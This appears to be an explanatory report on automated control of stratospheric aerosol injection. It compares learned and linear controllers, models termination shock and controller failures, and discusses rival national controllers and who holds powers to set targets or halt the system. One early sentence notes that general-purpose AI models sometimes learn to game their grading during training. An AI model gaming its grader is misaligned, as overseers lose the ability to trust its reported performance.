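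Testing a strategy in a second climate model can reveal errors in the first model, but not a flaw in the objective. When Dubey and colleagues optimized only average land temperature, the resulting strategy in each of their three models concentrated cooling at the equator, which had dried the tropics in JAX-GCM. They found the drying by examining rainfall, which the objective left out, and they recommend judging any strategy on variables that its objective omits.

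General-purpose AI models sometimes learn to game their grading during training. A network that only turns climate maps into seven aerosol amounts cannot tamper with its grader, but training can still reward it for getting a high score in an unwanted way.

### Learned policies and linear controllers

Nobody seems to have run a learned policy and the standard controller on the same task. The nearest comparison comes from Dubey and colleagues, who also calculated a constant strategy by assuming that the climate responds linearly. It did worse than the learned strategy on every variable, although it used less cooling. In their model, warming the tropical ocean changed land temperature about twice as much per degree as cooling it did, which a linear calculation cannot represent. But feedback, which their linear strategy lacked, might have corrected some of the error.

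Stability is easier to analyse for a linear controller than for one trained with RL. Engineers can calculate how much extra delay or gain a linear controller can take before it oscillates, at least for a linear approximation of the climate. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that RL offers no guarantee of stability. They first tested their algorithm in 21 versions of a very simple climate model, and it remained stable in all of them, but such tests cover only the conditions the researchers chose. The linear guarantee is also limited by the accuracy of the model behind it. In UKESM1, the standard controller kept moving sulfur between two sites with little effect.

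The two approaches also differ in how easily people can check them. A reviewer can recalculate the standard controller's schedule by hand, but may not be able to explain why a neural network's output changed, even after recomputing it exactly. Feeding the network artificial maps, such as one with a warm Arctic and everything else on target, would reveal some of its behaviour. This is a reasonable safety test, but it samples only a few of a very large number of possible responses.

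RL needs a lot of simulated data, but this is less of an obstacle because the standard controller needs a lot too. The trial runs for the standard controller took at least 420 simulated years, while training the RL policy in the simple model took about 1,000. Quan and colleagues estimate that training in a state-of-the-art climate model might take 3,000 simulated years, or about two months on 2,000 processors. Designing a linear controller also takes a lot of manual work, which RL partly replaces with computing time.

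Changing the objective is the greater difficulty for a learned policy. If governments agreed on a new temperature target, operators of the standard controller could enter it and keep the same influence matrix. Quan and colleagues, by contrast, trained a separate policy for each of their three tasks. A learned policy might tolerate a small change of target, but new regional weights would probably require retraining and retesting.

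The strongest argument for RL is that it can handle complicated objectives. Linear controllers have so far managed at most three climate targets at once, while the reward in the RL study covers temperature and water at every latitude. The two are not directly comparable, because the standard controller is designed to bring each of its three measures to its target, whereas the RL policy improves one combined score and can let some latitudes get worse if others gain more. The policy has to make such trade-offs because it has only seven settings to adjust.

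A fair test would give both controllers the same injection sites, climate model and objective, then run them under emissions scenarios not used to design either one. It should also include a hybrid, in which a learned search finds a good injection pattern, researchers publish it as a fixed feedforward, and the standard controller makes the yearly corrections. People could then examine the pattern before deployment, and the neural network would have no part in the yearly decisions. The success of constant cooling in JAX-GCM suggests that the hybrid might lose little performance, though the warming there was also constant.

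## What happens when injection stops, and what cannot be undone

Whichever algorithm sets the injection rates, a long-running programme hides warming that greenhouse gases would otherwise cause. The haze falls out within a year or two, but much of the extra carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a sudden stop could lead to termination shock. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) sets out three conditions for this: the programme is producing a lot of cooling, it stops suddenly, and nobody restarts it for many months or longer.

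### How fast the warming returns

The planet's energy balance determines the speed. Geoffroy (2012) describes a simple model with two layers. The upper one represents the air, the land and the upper ocean, and the lower one represents the deep ocean. In its most basic form, the model is:

- C dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − D)
- B dD/dt = γ(T − D)

T and D are the extra warming of the upper and lower layers, and C and B are their heat capacities. F is the forcing that returns as the haze disappears. For each degree of warming, the planet radiates an extra λ watts per square metre to space, and γ sets how easily heat flows into the deep ocean.

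If a programme masks a forcing M and 37% of the haze remains after one year, the returning forcing after t years is:

F = M (1 − e^(−t))

*Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) lists published average parameters for a group of full climate models: C = 7.3, B = 106, λ = 1.13 and γ = 0.73. With these values, the extra warming compared with keeping the haze constant is:

| Time after injection stops | Small programme (0.5 watts per square metre) | Large programme (4 watts per square metre) |
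|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.02°C | 0.18°C |
| 5 years | 0.17°C | 1.35°C |
| 10 years | 0.24°C | 1.94°C |
| Eventually | 0.44°C | 3.54°C |

The large programme masks slightly more than the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The figures leave out any further rise in greenhouse gases. They also depend on λ, which differs between climate models. Varying λ by one standard deviation either way gives a ten-year warming of 1.7°C to 2.2°C for the large programme.

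Warming is slow in the first year after injection stops because much of the haze remains and the upper ocean takes time to warm. For the large programme, warming is fastest in the second and third years, at about a third of a degree a year.

Parker and Irvine suggest that a shock becomes possible once a programme produces a few tenths of a degree of cooling. They start from an earlier proposal to limit the extra warming to 0.2°C per decade. About half of the eventual warming appears within a decade, so this limit corresponds to about 0.4°C of cooling. The small programme in the table is close to that threshold.

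The same limit of 0.2°C per decade means phasing out injection over 50 years for each degree of cooling. The original four-site simulation, which was offsetting nearly 5°C by 2099, would therefore need about 250 years to wind down. Phasing out the large programme's injection steadily over five years would lower the year-10 warming only from 1.9°C to 1.7°C, and *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) accordingly treats a five-year phase-out as a rapid cessation.

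Restarting is much more effective. In the two-layer model, if the large programme stops and then resumes its old injection rate, the extra warming peaks at less than 0.1°C for a three-month outage, about 0.3°C for a one-year outage and 0.7°C for a two-year outage. SRM360's *Termination shock*, which draws on simulations by Farley and colleagues, likewise explains that a restart within a few months could avoid the rapid warming. There is no sharp deadline, so even a late restart would be worthwhile.

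### Evidence from climate models and ecology

*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) compared 11 climate models in an experiment called G2. Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year while the modellers dimmed the sun to compensate. After 50 years, they restored full sunlight at once and continued the runs for another 20 years.

In every model, the planet warmed quickly towards the temperature it would have had without dimming. On average, the gap shrank to 37% of its initial size in 6.3 years. During the first decade, the planet warmed 4.1 times as fast as it did under rising carbon dioxide alone, and global rainfall increased 6.9 times as fast. The Arctic warmed by about 2.4°C in that decade, compared with 0.7°C per decade without dimming.

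These figures imply about 1.2°C of global warming in the first decade. The two-layer model gives about 1.4°C for the same forcing, so it is reasonably accurate here but somewhat overestimates the warming.

Changes in regional rainfall differed much more between models, although most simulated drying around the Caribbean and the Mediterranean. The models also differed on whether global plant growth would speed up or slow down.

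Haze would fade gradually, whereas the sun in G2 returned to full strength at once. One model, HadGEM2-ES, also ran G4, an experiment with stratospheric aerosols. The gap took 8.3 years to shrink to 37% of its original size in G4 and 6.4 years in G2, a difference Jones and colleagues concluded is not large.

*Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (2014) reports that warming over land after a sudden stop would be well outside twentieth-century experience. Newer work focuses on regional effects. For example, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection geoengineering deployment and termination*, used several models to study extreme temperatures and rainfall in China. There seems to be no published simulation from 2025 or 2026 in which an automated controller fails and people take over.

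For plants and animals, the speed of warming matters as well as the amount. To measure how fast a species would have to move to stay at the same temperature, ecologists divide the rate of warming by how much temperature changes with distance. If a plain warms by 0.05°C a year and is 0.005°C cooler with each kilometre towards the pole, a species there would have to move 10 kilometres a year. On a mountainside, it could find the same temperature much closer.

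The G4 simulations, run with four climate models, inject 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year at the equator from 2020 and stop in 2070. In the decade after injection stops, temperature zones move at a median speed of 10.4 kilometres a year on land and 12.8 in the ocean. According to SRM360's *What is termination shock*, species would have to migrate almost three times as fast as under moderate warming without injection.

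If injection stopped, climate zones in the regions with the most mammal species would move at 9.8 kilometres a year, faster than the typical dispersal speed of 93% of mammals in a broad sample. Recorded shifts in animals' ranges have averaged about 1.7 kilometres a year. On 29% of the land surface, zones of suitable temperature and zones of suitable rainfall would also move in very different directions, at more than twice their combined speed without injection.

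These speeds measure exposure and do not predict how many species would die out. Some species can tolerate several degrees of warming without moving, and the simulations assume that nobody restarts the injection. But G4 is not an extreme scenario, because its emissions are moderate and it injects about a tenth as much as the original four-site simulation did at its end.

### Can a programme protect itself against a sudden stop?

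Parker and Irvine argue that fairly simple precautions would prevent most shocks. A large programme would fly hundreds of aircraft, probably from many airfields, so a physical attack would have to be very well coordinated to stop them all. If several countries kept spare aircraft, one of them could take over during the months before temperatures rose much.

They also argue that a restart would be affordable even after a disaster. If the first year cost $50 billion, a generous estimate, world economic output would have to fall by more than 90% before the cost exceeded 1% of the remaining output of the 20 largest economies. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%. It would similarly be difficult to stop injection deliberately, because opponents would have to prevent every capable country from continuing.

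Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, reply that one disaster could disable both the programme and its backups. Their clearest example is a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, which could cut off electricity for months or possibly years. It could also damage satellites and aircraft electronics in many countries at once. After a nuclear war, surviving governments might neglect the injection while trying to feed people. The planet could then cool sharply under the smoke and warm sharply once both the smoke and the haze cleared.

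They also doubt that governments would act just because they could afford to. An extra three billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have been worth an estimated $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion, yet production remained too low.

The vaccine example is persuasive about building backups, which cost money long before anyone needs them, but less so about whether a government would use aircraft that were already fuelled and crewed. Tang and Kemp's strongest point is that a slow phase-out prolongs exposure to risks such as nuclear war. They cite one model that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one such war would be 36% over 50 years and about 60% over a century. Estimates of this kind are very uncertain, and a war might not stop every fleet.

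The two sides also have different programmes in mind. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021), an earlier version of the argument, accepts that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk. Parker and Irvine accept that a global catastrophe could stop injection everywhere, and that their conclusions would change if the technology proved much more expensive than expected.

The number of countries that could maintain a backup matters. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the global thermostat. If that is because deployment is expensive or difficult, fewer countries could also resume injection after a failure.

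Some studies assume that injection never restarts. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) uses an economic model with a constant yearly risk of termination and no resumption. Such a model can represent a lasting collapse, but it can't show how much backup aircraft are worth. The disagreement has also reached newspapers, where *‘Termination shock’* (Pierrehumbert, Slingo and colleagues, 2026) asked readers to trust experts' warnings about the planetary risks.

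Automation adds another way for all the fleets to fail together. Parker and Irvine note that a cyberattack might conceivably disable an entire system at once. Twenty air bases on four continents offer little protection against this if the same software controls them all. Each base would need a copy of its flight schedule and the ability to follow it without the controller.

### Three failures of an automated system

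Suppose the large programme, which masks 4 watts per square metre, has been running for decades when its controller fails. The consequences depend on what the aircraft do next.

If the software halts but the aircraft keep repeating the previous year's flights, the haze stays the same while greenhouse gases keep rising. In the original four-site simulation, which assumed very high emissions, the warming to be offset grew by about 0.06°C a year, so the planet's temperature would drift from its target no faster than that.

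If injection drops to zero, for example because every base waits for a new order, the result is a termination shock.

The controller may also set injection too high because of a faulty sensor, a wrong target or an attack. If injection is 50% too high and cooling is proportional to injection, the extra cooling is half as large as the warming after a complete stop. Diminishing returns would reduce the extra cooling somewhat.

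| Failure | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software halts, last year's flights continue | Up to 0.06°C warmer | Up to 0.3°C warmer | Up to 0.6°C warmer |
| Injection drops to zero | 0.2°C warmer | 1.4°C warmer | 1.9°C warmer |
| Injection runs 50% too high | 0.1°C cooler | 0.7°C cooler | 1.0°C cooler |

The middle row leaves out the continuing rise in greenhouse gases, which would add at most the amounts in the first row.

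A software halt is therefore by far the mildest of the three. If nothing else changed, people would have years to repair or replace the controller. The main exception would be a large volcanic eruption, because the aircraft would keep adding haze to a stratosphere that already had too much.

Injecting too much sulfur causes harm more slowly than people may expect, but operators can't remove the excess and must wait for it to fall out. If they grounded every aircraft, a haze that was 50% too thick would return to its intended level in about five months, and they would then have to resume normal flights. Extra sulfur in only one hemisphere would be more urgent because it could shift the tropical rains.

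A programme with twice as many aircraft as it needs can survive the loss of half its fleet, but faulty software with access to all the aircraft could also use the spares to double the injection. The spare aircraft should therefore need a human order to fly.

### What a safe default would be

Engineers often design machines to stop when something goes wrong. A train's dead man's switch, for example, applies the brakes if the driver lets go. Stopping is also the safe choice for many computing jobs. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Once stopped, the job produces nothing further, so the company can usually take its time deciding what to do.

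An injection programme could stop its software just as quickly. But 35 seconds after the last aircraft landed, almost all the haze would still be there, and 92% would remain after a month. By the time the haze had gone, stopping injection would be causing harm. The software and the aircraft therefore need separate off-switches, and shutting down the software must not ground the aircraft.

The figures above suggest that while a programme produces less than a few tenths of a degree of cooling, it can safely stop injection if its controller fails or its operators are in doubt, although none of the studies of termination shock proposes a default for a failed controller. Operators would also know least about side effects at this stage. If the programme only held temperature steady against underlying warming of 0.2°C per decade, it would reach 0.4°C of cooling in about 20 years, or in about seven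 with the very high emissions of the original simulation. A programme that also reversed earlier warming would get there sooner, especially if it began with heavy injection, as one learned policy did.

Once an abrupt stop to injection would cause a termination shock, the default should be to continue injecting. If the controller fails or someone switches it off, the aircraft should keep flying the last schedule that people approved. This is safer than following the software's last schedule, which might have prompted the halt. The approved schedule should remain in force until people replace it. If it had an expiry date, a delayed meeting to renew it would stop injection and cause the shock.

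Holding should have firm limits:

- A cap on the tonnes released at each site, which the software cannot raise.
- A written plan for cutting injection after a large eruption, which people can carry out without the controller.
- A slow phase-out as the normal way to end the programme, with a complete stop only for a short, planned correction or for harm worse than the shock itself.

Approving a schedule that rises each year would reduce the drift if the prediction behind it was good. In the original simulation, the feedforward would have overcooled the planet by about 0.02°C a year, while a frozen schedule would have allowed up to 0.06°C of warming a year. But if emissions fell unexpectedly, a rising schedule would keep adding unneeded haze, so a constant one is probably better for the first year or two.

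When the controller restarts, operators should also reset its accumulated error. Otherwise, the error built up during the warm years of the outage (integrator windup) could make it inject too much and overcool the planet.

This default disadvantages people who believe the injection is hurting them, because injection continues while they make their case. Stopping abruptly could harm them too, but they may not believe that if they hear it only from the programme. So it matters a great deal who may order each kind of stop.

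### What is reversible

The haze is the most reversible part of a programme, and almost none of it would remain five years after the last flight. In the two-layer model, surface temperature has a fast response with a time constant of about 4 years and a slow one, due to the deep ocean, of about 240 years. Most of the surface warming after a stop would therefore arrive within a decade or two, but the ocean would go on adjusting for centuries.

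A programme's effects can persist in ocean currents and ice long after its haze has disappeared. *Legacy of stratospheric aerosol injection for limiting global warming* (Tjiputra, Olivié and colleagues, 2026) simulated three temporary programmes, one injecting in the tropics and one at the middle latitudes of each hemisphere. All three kept global temperature from overshooting a warming limit. But for centuries after injection ended, temperatures in the far north depended strongly on how the programme had changed the Atlantic overturning circulation, and this altered the later course of Arctic sea ice and permafrost. Two programmes with the same global temperature record could therefore leave different climates.

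This result comes from a conference abstract about one model, so it needs checking in others.

Restarting injection two years after a failure could bring the global temperature back down, but a frog species that lived on only one mountain and died out in the meantime would be lost permanently. This is a good reason to judge a default by the fastest warming it could cause, as well as by its average error.

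Injection is needed to hold temperatures down for as long as greenhouse gas concentrations stay high. Phasing it out slowly prevents sudden warming but still lets the warming that injection had masked return, and only removing the greenhouse gases would prevent that. Without large-scale removal, societies would have to continue injection for a very long time or accept a hotter climate.

If many countries can keep the programme going, a sudden stop is less likely, but Parker and Irvine acknowledge that people harmed by the programme may then be unable to end it, particularly if they are poor and have little political influence. Automation could deepen this dependence if people lost the skills to run the programme by hand. Regular periods of manual operation would help preserve those skills.

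Not cooling the planet would also cause irreversible harm. Parker and Irvine cite evidence that warming of 2°C rather than 1.5°C would mean significantly more sea-level rise and coral bleaching. In the preprint of their ozone study, Jörimann and colleagues wrote that injection could help prevent some irreversible tipping points, though their simulations were not designed to test this. In the G4 simulations, temperature zones nearly stopped moving in the richest wildlife areas on land when injection began. But injection stayed constant while greenhouse gases rose, so within decades the zones were moving about as fast as they would have without injection.

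Horton argues in *Solar Geoengineering Landscape Analysis* that people should weigh the risks of injection against those of a warming world without it. He cites a simulation in which halving the warming from doubled carbon dioxide generally reduced climate impacts without making any region worse off. But averages over regions and years are not enough to make this comparison, because a programme would replace fairly steady damage with less damage in most years and a small chance of much more. A moderate programme with tested backups and falling emissions could well prevent more extinctions than it risked. The case is much weaker for a programme that masks several degrees of warming while emissions continue, because the warming that a failure would release grows with each year of injection.

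## When several actors run their own controllers

In the simulations described so far, a single controller decides every injection. If two countries each ran one, each controller would react to the other's haze as well as to greenhouse gases, because both would measure the same global temperature. This would cause trouble mainly if the countries wanted different temperatures.

### Two controllers with different targets

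Suppose countries A and B both use the integral part of the standard controller to manage global mean temperature, and A's target is 0.5°C colder than B's. Each country changes its own haze, h, in proportion to how far the temperature T is from its own target:

- dhA/dt = k (T − TA)
- dhB/dt = k (T − TB)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

d(hA − hB)/dt = k (TB − TA)

T has dropped out, so the gap between the two countries' haze grows at a constant rate whatever the climate does. This calculation doesn't seem to appear in any published study, but it follows directly from the control equations. With the 2017 gain of 0.028, the gap grows by 0.014 in optical depth each year, or roughly 1.1 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, added every year. (The published conversion gives about 0.8 million tonnes, and the ratio of sulfur to haze at the end of the original run gives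 1.4 million.)

For example, suppose the planet needs 1.0°C of cooling to reach B's target and 1.5°C to reach A's, and the two countries start with equal amounts of haze. The temperature settles halfway between the targets, which is 0.25°C too warm for A and 0.25°C too cold for B. Each year A adds 0.007 of optical depth and B removes the same amount, so total optical depth stays at about 0.24 and global temperature barely changes. After about 17 years, B has stopped injecting and can't offset A's further increases, which cool the planet to A's target.

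Rising greenhouse gases would slow B's retreat, because both countries would have to add haze to offset the extra warming. By the same equations, the very-high-emissions scenario would slow the retreat to about a fifth of its speed without rising greenhouse gases, but would not reverse it.

Regional climate could change a lot during those 17 years even while global temperature stays steady. If A injects at 15°N and B at 15°S, the haze moves into the Northern Hemisphere as B withdraws, which tends to push the tropical rain belt south. A panel that checked only global temperature would miss the shift, though it could see it clearly in the two injection records.

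B would also be a poor backup unless its engineers had guarded against integrator windup. If the planet stays 0.5°C below B's target for ten years, B's controller accumulates an error of −5°C-years. If A's programme then failed and the planet warmed to 1°C above B's target, the controller would need about five years to cancel that error and start injection, by which time most of the termination shock would have passed.

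If B can also warm the planet, for example by releasing a powerful short-lived greenhouse gas, B doesn't have to stop at zero. A keeps adding haze and B keeps adding warming, and the temperature stays halfway between their targets until one of them runs out of capacity. After 30 years, A would have added 0.21 of optical depth, which would take about as much sulfur every year as Pinatubo released, with no extra cooling. If B's warming agent then disappeared, the planet would cool by about 1.1°C.

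### The free driver

Economists use the term "free driver" for the actor who wants the most cooling and can therefore set it for everyone. According to an LSE commentary on geoengineering, one nation or even one billionaire could change the climate of the whole planet if the technology is cheap enough. Cutting emissions has the opposite problem, because it is expensive and each country would prefer others to pay. When cooling is cheap, cooperation has to "restrain rather than increase action" (Smith 2018).

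The two controllers produce the free-driver outcome, although neither country planned it. B withdraws because its rule requires it, and A gets its preferred climate. In the earlier example of two regions that want 1.0 and 0.6 units of cooling, a free driver would choose 1.0. The combined loss would be 0.16, twice the loss at the equal-weight compromise of 0.80 but far below the 1.36 with no programme.

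In 2015, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a voting rule to address the free-driver problem. Any increase in cooling would need a supermajority, whose size would depend on how much worse too much cooling is than too little. Suppose a degree of overcooling harms every country three times as much as a degree of undercooling. Total harm is then lowest at the level where exactly three-quarters of countries would like more cooling, so requiring a 75% vote for each increase would stop the increases at that level. In Weitzman's model, the rule achieves the same result as full cooperation.

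Exaggerating also helps a country less under this rule than under a weighted average. A country that wants 1.0 units but claims to want 1.4 would cast the same vote either way on an increase from 0.7 to 0.8. But the rule needs an agreed ratio of harms, and a country that fears losing its monsoon may set that ratio much higher than its neighbours do. The rule also works only if the countries that lose the vote don't deploy on their own.

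Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested the free-driver prediction in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants represented countries with different preferred levels of geoengineering, and their payments depended on the group's total. As the theory predicts, the total exceeded the efficient level, which reduced the participants' combined earnings. When participants could also counteract each other's geoengineering, the losses were heavy and earnings became very unequal. These effects were worse in larger groups than in pairs.

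People playing for small payments are only a rough model of governments, which negotiate for years and can punish each other through trade or force. The experiment is better evidence that the incentive can affect behaviour than that states would act on it.

A year earlier, Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz had analysed counter-geoengineering with a game-theory model in which countries prefer different temperatures. They found that the free driver can't simply impose its preferred temperature when other countries are able to warm the planet back up. Instead, the countries may escalate in opposite directions, which leaves them worse off. They may agree to a moratorium on both technologies, which can be better or worse than free driving. Or they may deploy solar geoengineering together, which is better. The outcome depends mainly on how far apart their preferred temperatures are.

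The two controllers with unlimited capacity can produce only the first of these outcomes. The standard controller has no term for cost and no model of an opponent, so it would keep escalating long after a government would have considered the cost and contacted the other side. This is a much better argument for human approval than the speed of the decisions. A government might still want its rival to believe that its counter-measures were automatic, since that would make the threat more credible. But automation would also make it harder to back down if the threat failed.

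### Simulations of actors who don't coordinate

In *Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors*, Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues (2026) gave each of two actors its own proportional-integral controller. Neither actor could see what the other was injecting. The climate model has only four boxes, an upper and a deep layer for each hemisphere. It calculates Indian monsoon rainfall with a formula based on differences in haze and temperature between the hemispheres.

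Greenhouse forcing rises to 4 watts per square metre over a century, stays there for 50 years and then declines. The controllers have no feedforward and update once a year. Each actor can inject up to a fixed maximum, typically no more than 10 million tonnes of sulfur a year (20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide).

| What the actors do | Result |
|---|---|
| One actor cools the Northern Hemisphere from 15°N | Target reached in about 20 years, but monsoon rainfall falls by 7% |
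| Each actor cools its own hemisphere | Both reach their targets and the monsoon is unchanged |
| Both cool the globe from the equator | Target reached, monsoon rainfall falls by 2.2% |
| One cools the north, the other starts 30 years later to restore the monsoon | Both reach their targets, and the south cools as much as the north |
| Both cool the globe, but one pauses for 20 years | About 0.5°C too warm during the pause, then an unequal split |
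| Both cool the globe, taking turns to stop for ten years | About 1°C too warm |
| Each cools its own hemisphere but stops for five years after overcooling it | About 0.5°C too warm, with swings of nearly 1°C |

Continuous injection worked fairly well even without coordination. Most of the problems came from stopping and starting injection, which Määttänen and colleagues included to simulate changes of government or public opinion. When only one actor stopped, the other increased its injection and prevented most of the warming. This supports the argument that several independent fleets make a termination shock less likely.

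None of the seven experiments gives two actors different targets for the same temperature, so they don't test the case that leads to a free driver. With the controller gains used in this study, a 0.5°C disagreement over the target would widen the gap between the actors' annual injections by about 0.6 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide each year.

The gap equation explains the unequal split after the 20-year pause. When the targets are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so any difference in injection persists. The actor that kept injecting had reached its maximum by the time the other returned. The returning actor had to add only enough to close the remaining temperature gap. Neither controller then had an error left to correct, so the actor that had not paused continued to inject nearly its maximum until greenhouse forcing began to fall 30 years later.

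The monsoon experiment is less reassuring than it looks. The two actors could both succeed because they controlled different variables from different latitudes. But the monsoon formula responds only to differences between the hemispheres, so cooling both equally will always restore the rain. In the full climate models, rainfall often changed even when temperatures were on target. Määttänen and colleagues doubt that a more complex model would give qualitatively different answers. They may be right about global temperature, but a four-box model can't show that for regional rainfall.

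Injection latitude matters even if two actors agree on a global temperature target. Petchetti and Visioni cite simulations in which tropical rainfall decreased more per degree of tropical cooling when the injection was closer to the equator. If an actor injecting at the equator paused and one injecting at 30° took over, the global temperature could stay the same while tropical rainfall changed.

The CRASSULA simulations, which Connolly used to train an emulator, were also designed to show what happens soon after one actor begins injecting alone. Connolly examined temperature, rainfall and ozone one and two years after the start. In the dissertation, Connolly notes that many single-location injections have unfavourable effects, including regional changes in rainfall, and argues for identifying the regions at risk in advance. The simulations leave out the ocean's slow response, so they can't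 show how rainfall would change later.

Connolly also warns that people may blame an extreme event on the injection, rightly or wrongly, which could lead to retaliation or a rival deployment. The CRASSULA runs don't include such reactions. Farley, MacMartin and colleagues built a test scenario for CIDER with three uncoordinated actors, but it also leaves out these reactions because it fixes the injections in advance.

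### Who could act alone?

The free-driver argument assumes that the country that wants the most cooling can pay for it. *Regional Economic Impacts and Emission Responses under Solar Radiation Modification* (Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) found that low-income countries tend to gain the most economically from solar geoengineering. If those countries also want the most cooling, the actors with the lowest temperature targets may have the fewest aircraft.

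In the two-controller example, the outcome then depends on A's capacity. B's target requires a total optical depth of 0.19 and A's requires 0.285. If B has enough aircraft to supply whatever is missing, the result is:

| A's maximum optical depth | A injects | B injects | Final cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.0°C, B's target |
| 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 1.3°C |
| 0.30 | 0.285 | 0 | 1.5°C, A's target |

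A country with a small fleet and a cold target wouldn't control the thermostat. It would only save B some sulfur.

Few countries could build a large fleet of aircraft for stratospheric aerosol injection. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a programme to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, which would need 1 to 10 million tonnes of sulfur a year and from just under a hundred to several hundred specialised aircraft. Only ten countries seem able to develop such aircraft: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Six also have access to suitable air bases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres.

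The direct cost would be tens of billions of dollars a year, which the largest companies and richest individuals could conceivably afford. But aerospace manufacturers depend so heavily on their governments that one would be unlikely to build a billionaire's fleet against its government's wishes. Horton and colleagues conclude that only the United States and China are powerful enough to go ahead alone against strong opposition. The Salata Institute reported a similar finding on rogue actors in November 2026.

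This makes a billionaire free driver implausible, but it leaves the more dangerous possibility that the free driver is the United States or China. Horton and colleagues write that nobody can know in the abstract whether those countries could stop each other. The two countries also have the greatest means to keep increasing injection, or to counteract it, for decades.

Their analysis covers a fast, global programme that they don't consider sensible, and it assumes that no third superpower emerges before mid-century. More countries might be able to run smaller or slower programmes. According to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, modified aircraft could carry out a lower-altitude deployment over the poles. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider whether non-state groups could jointly carry out solar geoengineering using large numbers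 of small balloons. Such a programme would have no single operator to negotiate with.

SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* adds that even powerful countries would face significant constraints on acting alone. A country's reasons for deploying may also have little to do with its preferred temperature. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, argues that a conspicuous programme could signal national power, which would make larger deployments more likely. Lazard sees governments and companies increasingly treating geoengineering as a way to gain a strategic edge. In *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, Möller and Young call for rethinking the subject because the international environment is becoming more aggressive.

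On this evidence, uncoordinated deployment by many countries seems unlikely in the next couple of decades, mainly because the aircraft don't exist. A later dispute between two large programmes is harder to rule out.

### How separate controllers could coexist

Two programmes would first need a common temperature record. If their targets were identical but one's thermometers read 0.05°C warmer than the other's, the controllers would behave as if the targets were 0.05°C apart, and the gap would slowly grow. Publishing injection data would also help, because each side could include the other's planned flights in its own feedforward instead of waiting for the temperature to change. Otherwise, each would have to infer the other's strategy from the climate, which could take years.

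A common target stops the gap from growing but doesn't correct an unfair split. For that, the countries could agree on shares and add a term that pulls each controller towards its own. With equal shares and a total haze of H, A's rule becomes:

dhA/dt = k (T − TA) − c (hA − H/2)

B's rule has the same form. The two new terms cancel when added, so they don't affect the total. If the targets are equal, the gap shrinks to zero. If they still differ by 0.5°C and c is 0.1 a year, the gap levels off at 0.14 instead of growing forever. In the earlier example, A would inject about 0.19 and B about 0.05, and the planet would stay halfway between their targets. A could do better for itself by dropping the term or by claiming a colder target, so B would need a way to check A's software or at least its flights.

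Agreed limits on each country's total would be easier to verify. Määttänen and colleagues describe an earlier proposal in which countries agree on a maximum amount of cooling, divide the work, for example according to their past emissions, and then act without a central authority. But the limits can determine which country's target is met. If A and B may each inject no more than 0.12, A reaches its limit, B supplies the other 0.07 needed for its own target, and the planet settles at B's preferred temperature. A would notice this during the negotiations, which would soon shift from tonnes to temperature.

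A limit on how fast each country may change its injection would only delay the outcome. In the example, a limit of 0.003 of optical depth a year would mean that B took about 40 years to withdraw, rather than 17. The limit would need an exception for emergencies so that one fleet could quickly replace another that had failed.

The countries would also have to coordinate their gains. Two controllers with the same target respond to a warm year like one controller with twice the gain, and in HadCM3L doubling the gain caused marked oscillation when decisions were made every two years. Määttänen and colleagues found that changing their gains by factors of two and ten made little difference, although a higher proportional gain made the injections react too strongly to noise. Their controllers acted every year, so the result may not apply to governments that decide less often. Two equal programmes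 could each use half the normal gain and agree that either may raise it if the other stops.

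## Who sets the target and who can switch the system off

Countries that agreed on a target, shares and limits would still have to decide who could change them later and who could stop the programme. An automated programme would involve at least seven such powers, and no international body currently holds any of them. Talati (2025) writes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that no existing institution can or will govern even the research. Without a new agreement, most of these powers would go to whichever government owned the aircraft.

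### Seven powers

| Power | Who could hold it today | What goes wrong if one party holds it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | The leaders of the deploying country or coalition | They choose the climate that suits them |
| Approving the algorithm | Their science agency, or the company that wrote the code | The developers pass their own work, including flaws they haven't noticed |
| Changing the target | The same leaders, by an ordinary government decision | The target moves with elections and heatwaves |
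| Approving each update | A panel those leaders appoint | The panel signs out of habit, or blocks a schedule for unrelated political reasons |
| Pausing the software | Whoever runs the servers | The holder freezes injection to win a concession, or refuses to pause a faulty controller |
| Grounding the aircraft | The operator, and any government with an air base on its territory | The holder can threaten everyone else with a termination shock |
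| Inspecting data and code | Anyone the operator lets in | Faults and broken promises stay hidden |

Dividing these powers helps only if the holders can use them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other actors. According to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), none of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing SAI, and countries that couldn't produce, interpret and check evidence could not take part on equal terms. Likewise, a right to inspect the controller's code would be of little use to a government without climate modellers, unless it could hire some whom the operator had not chosen.

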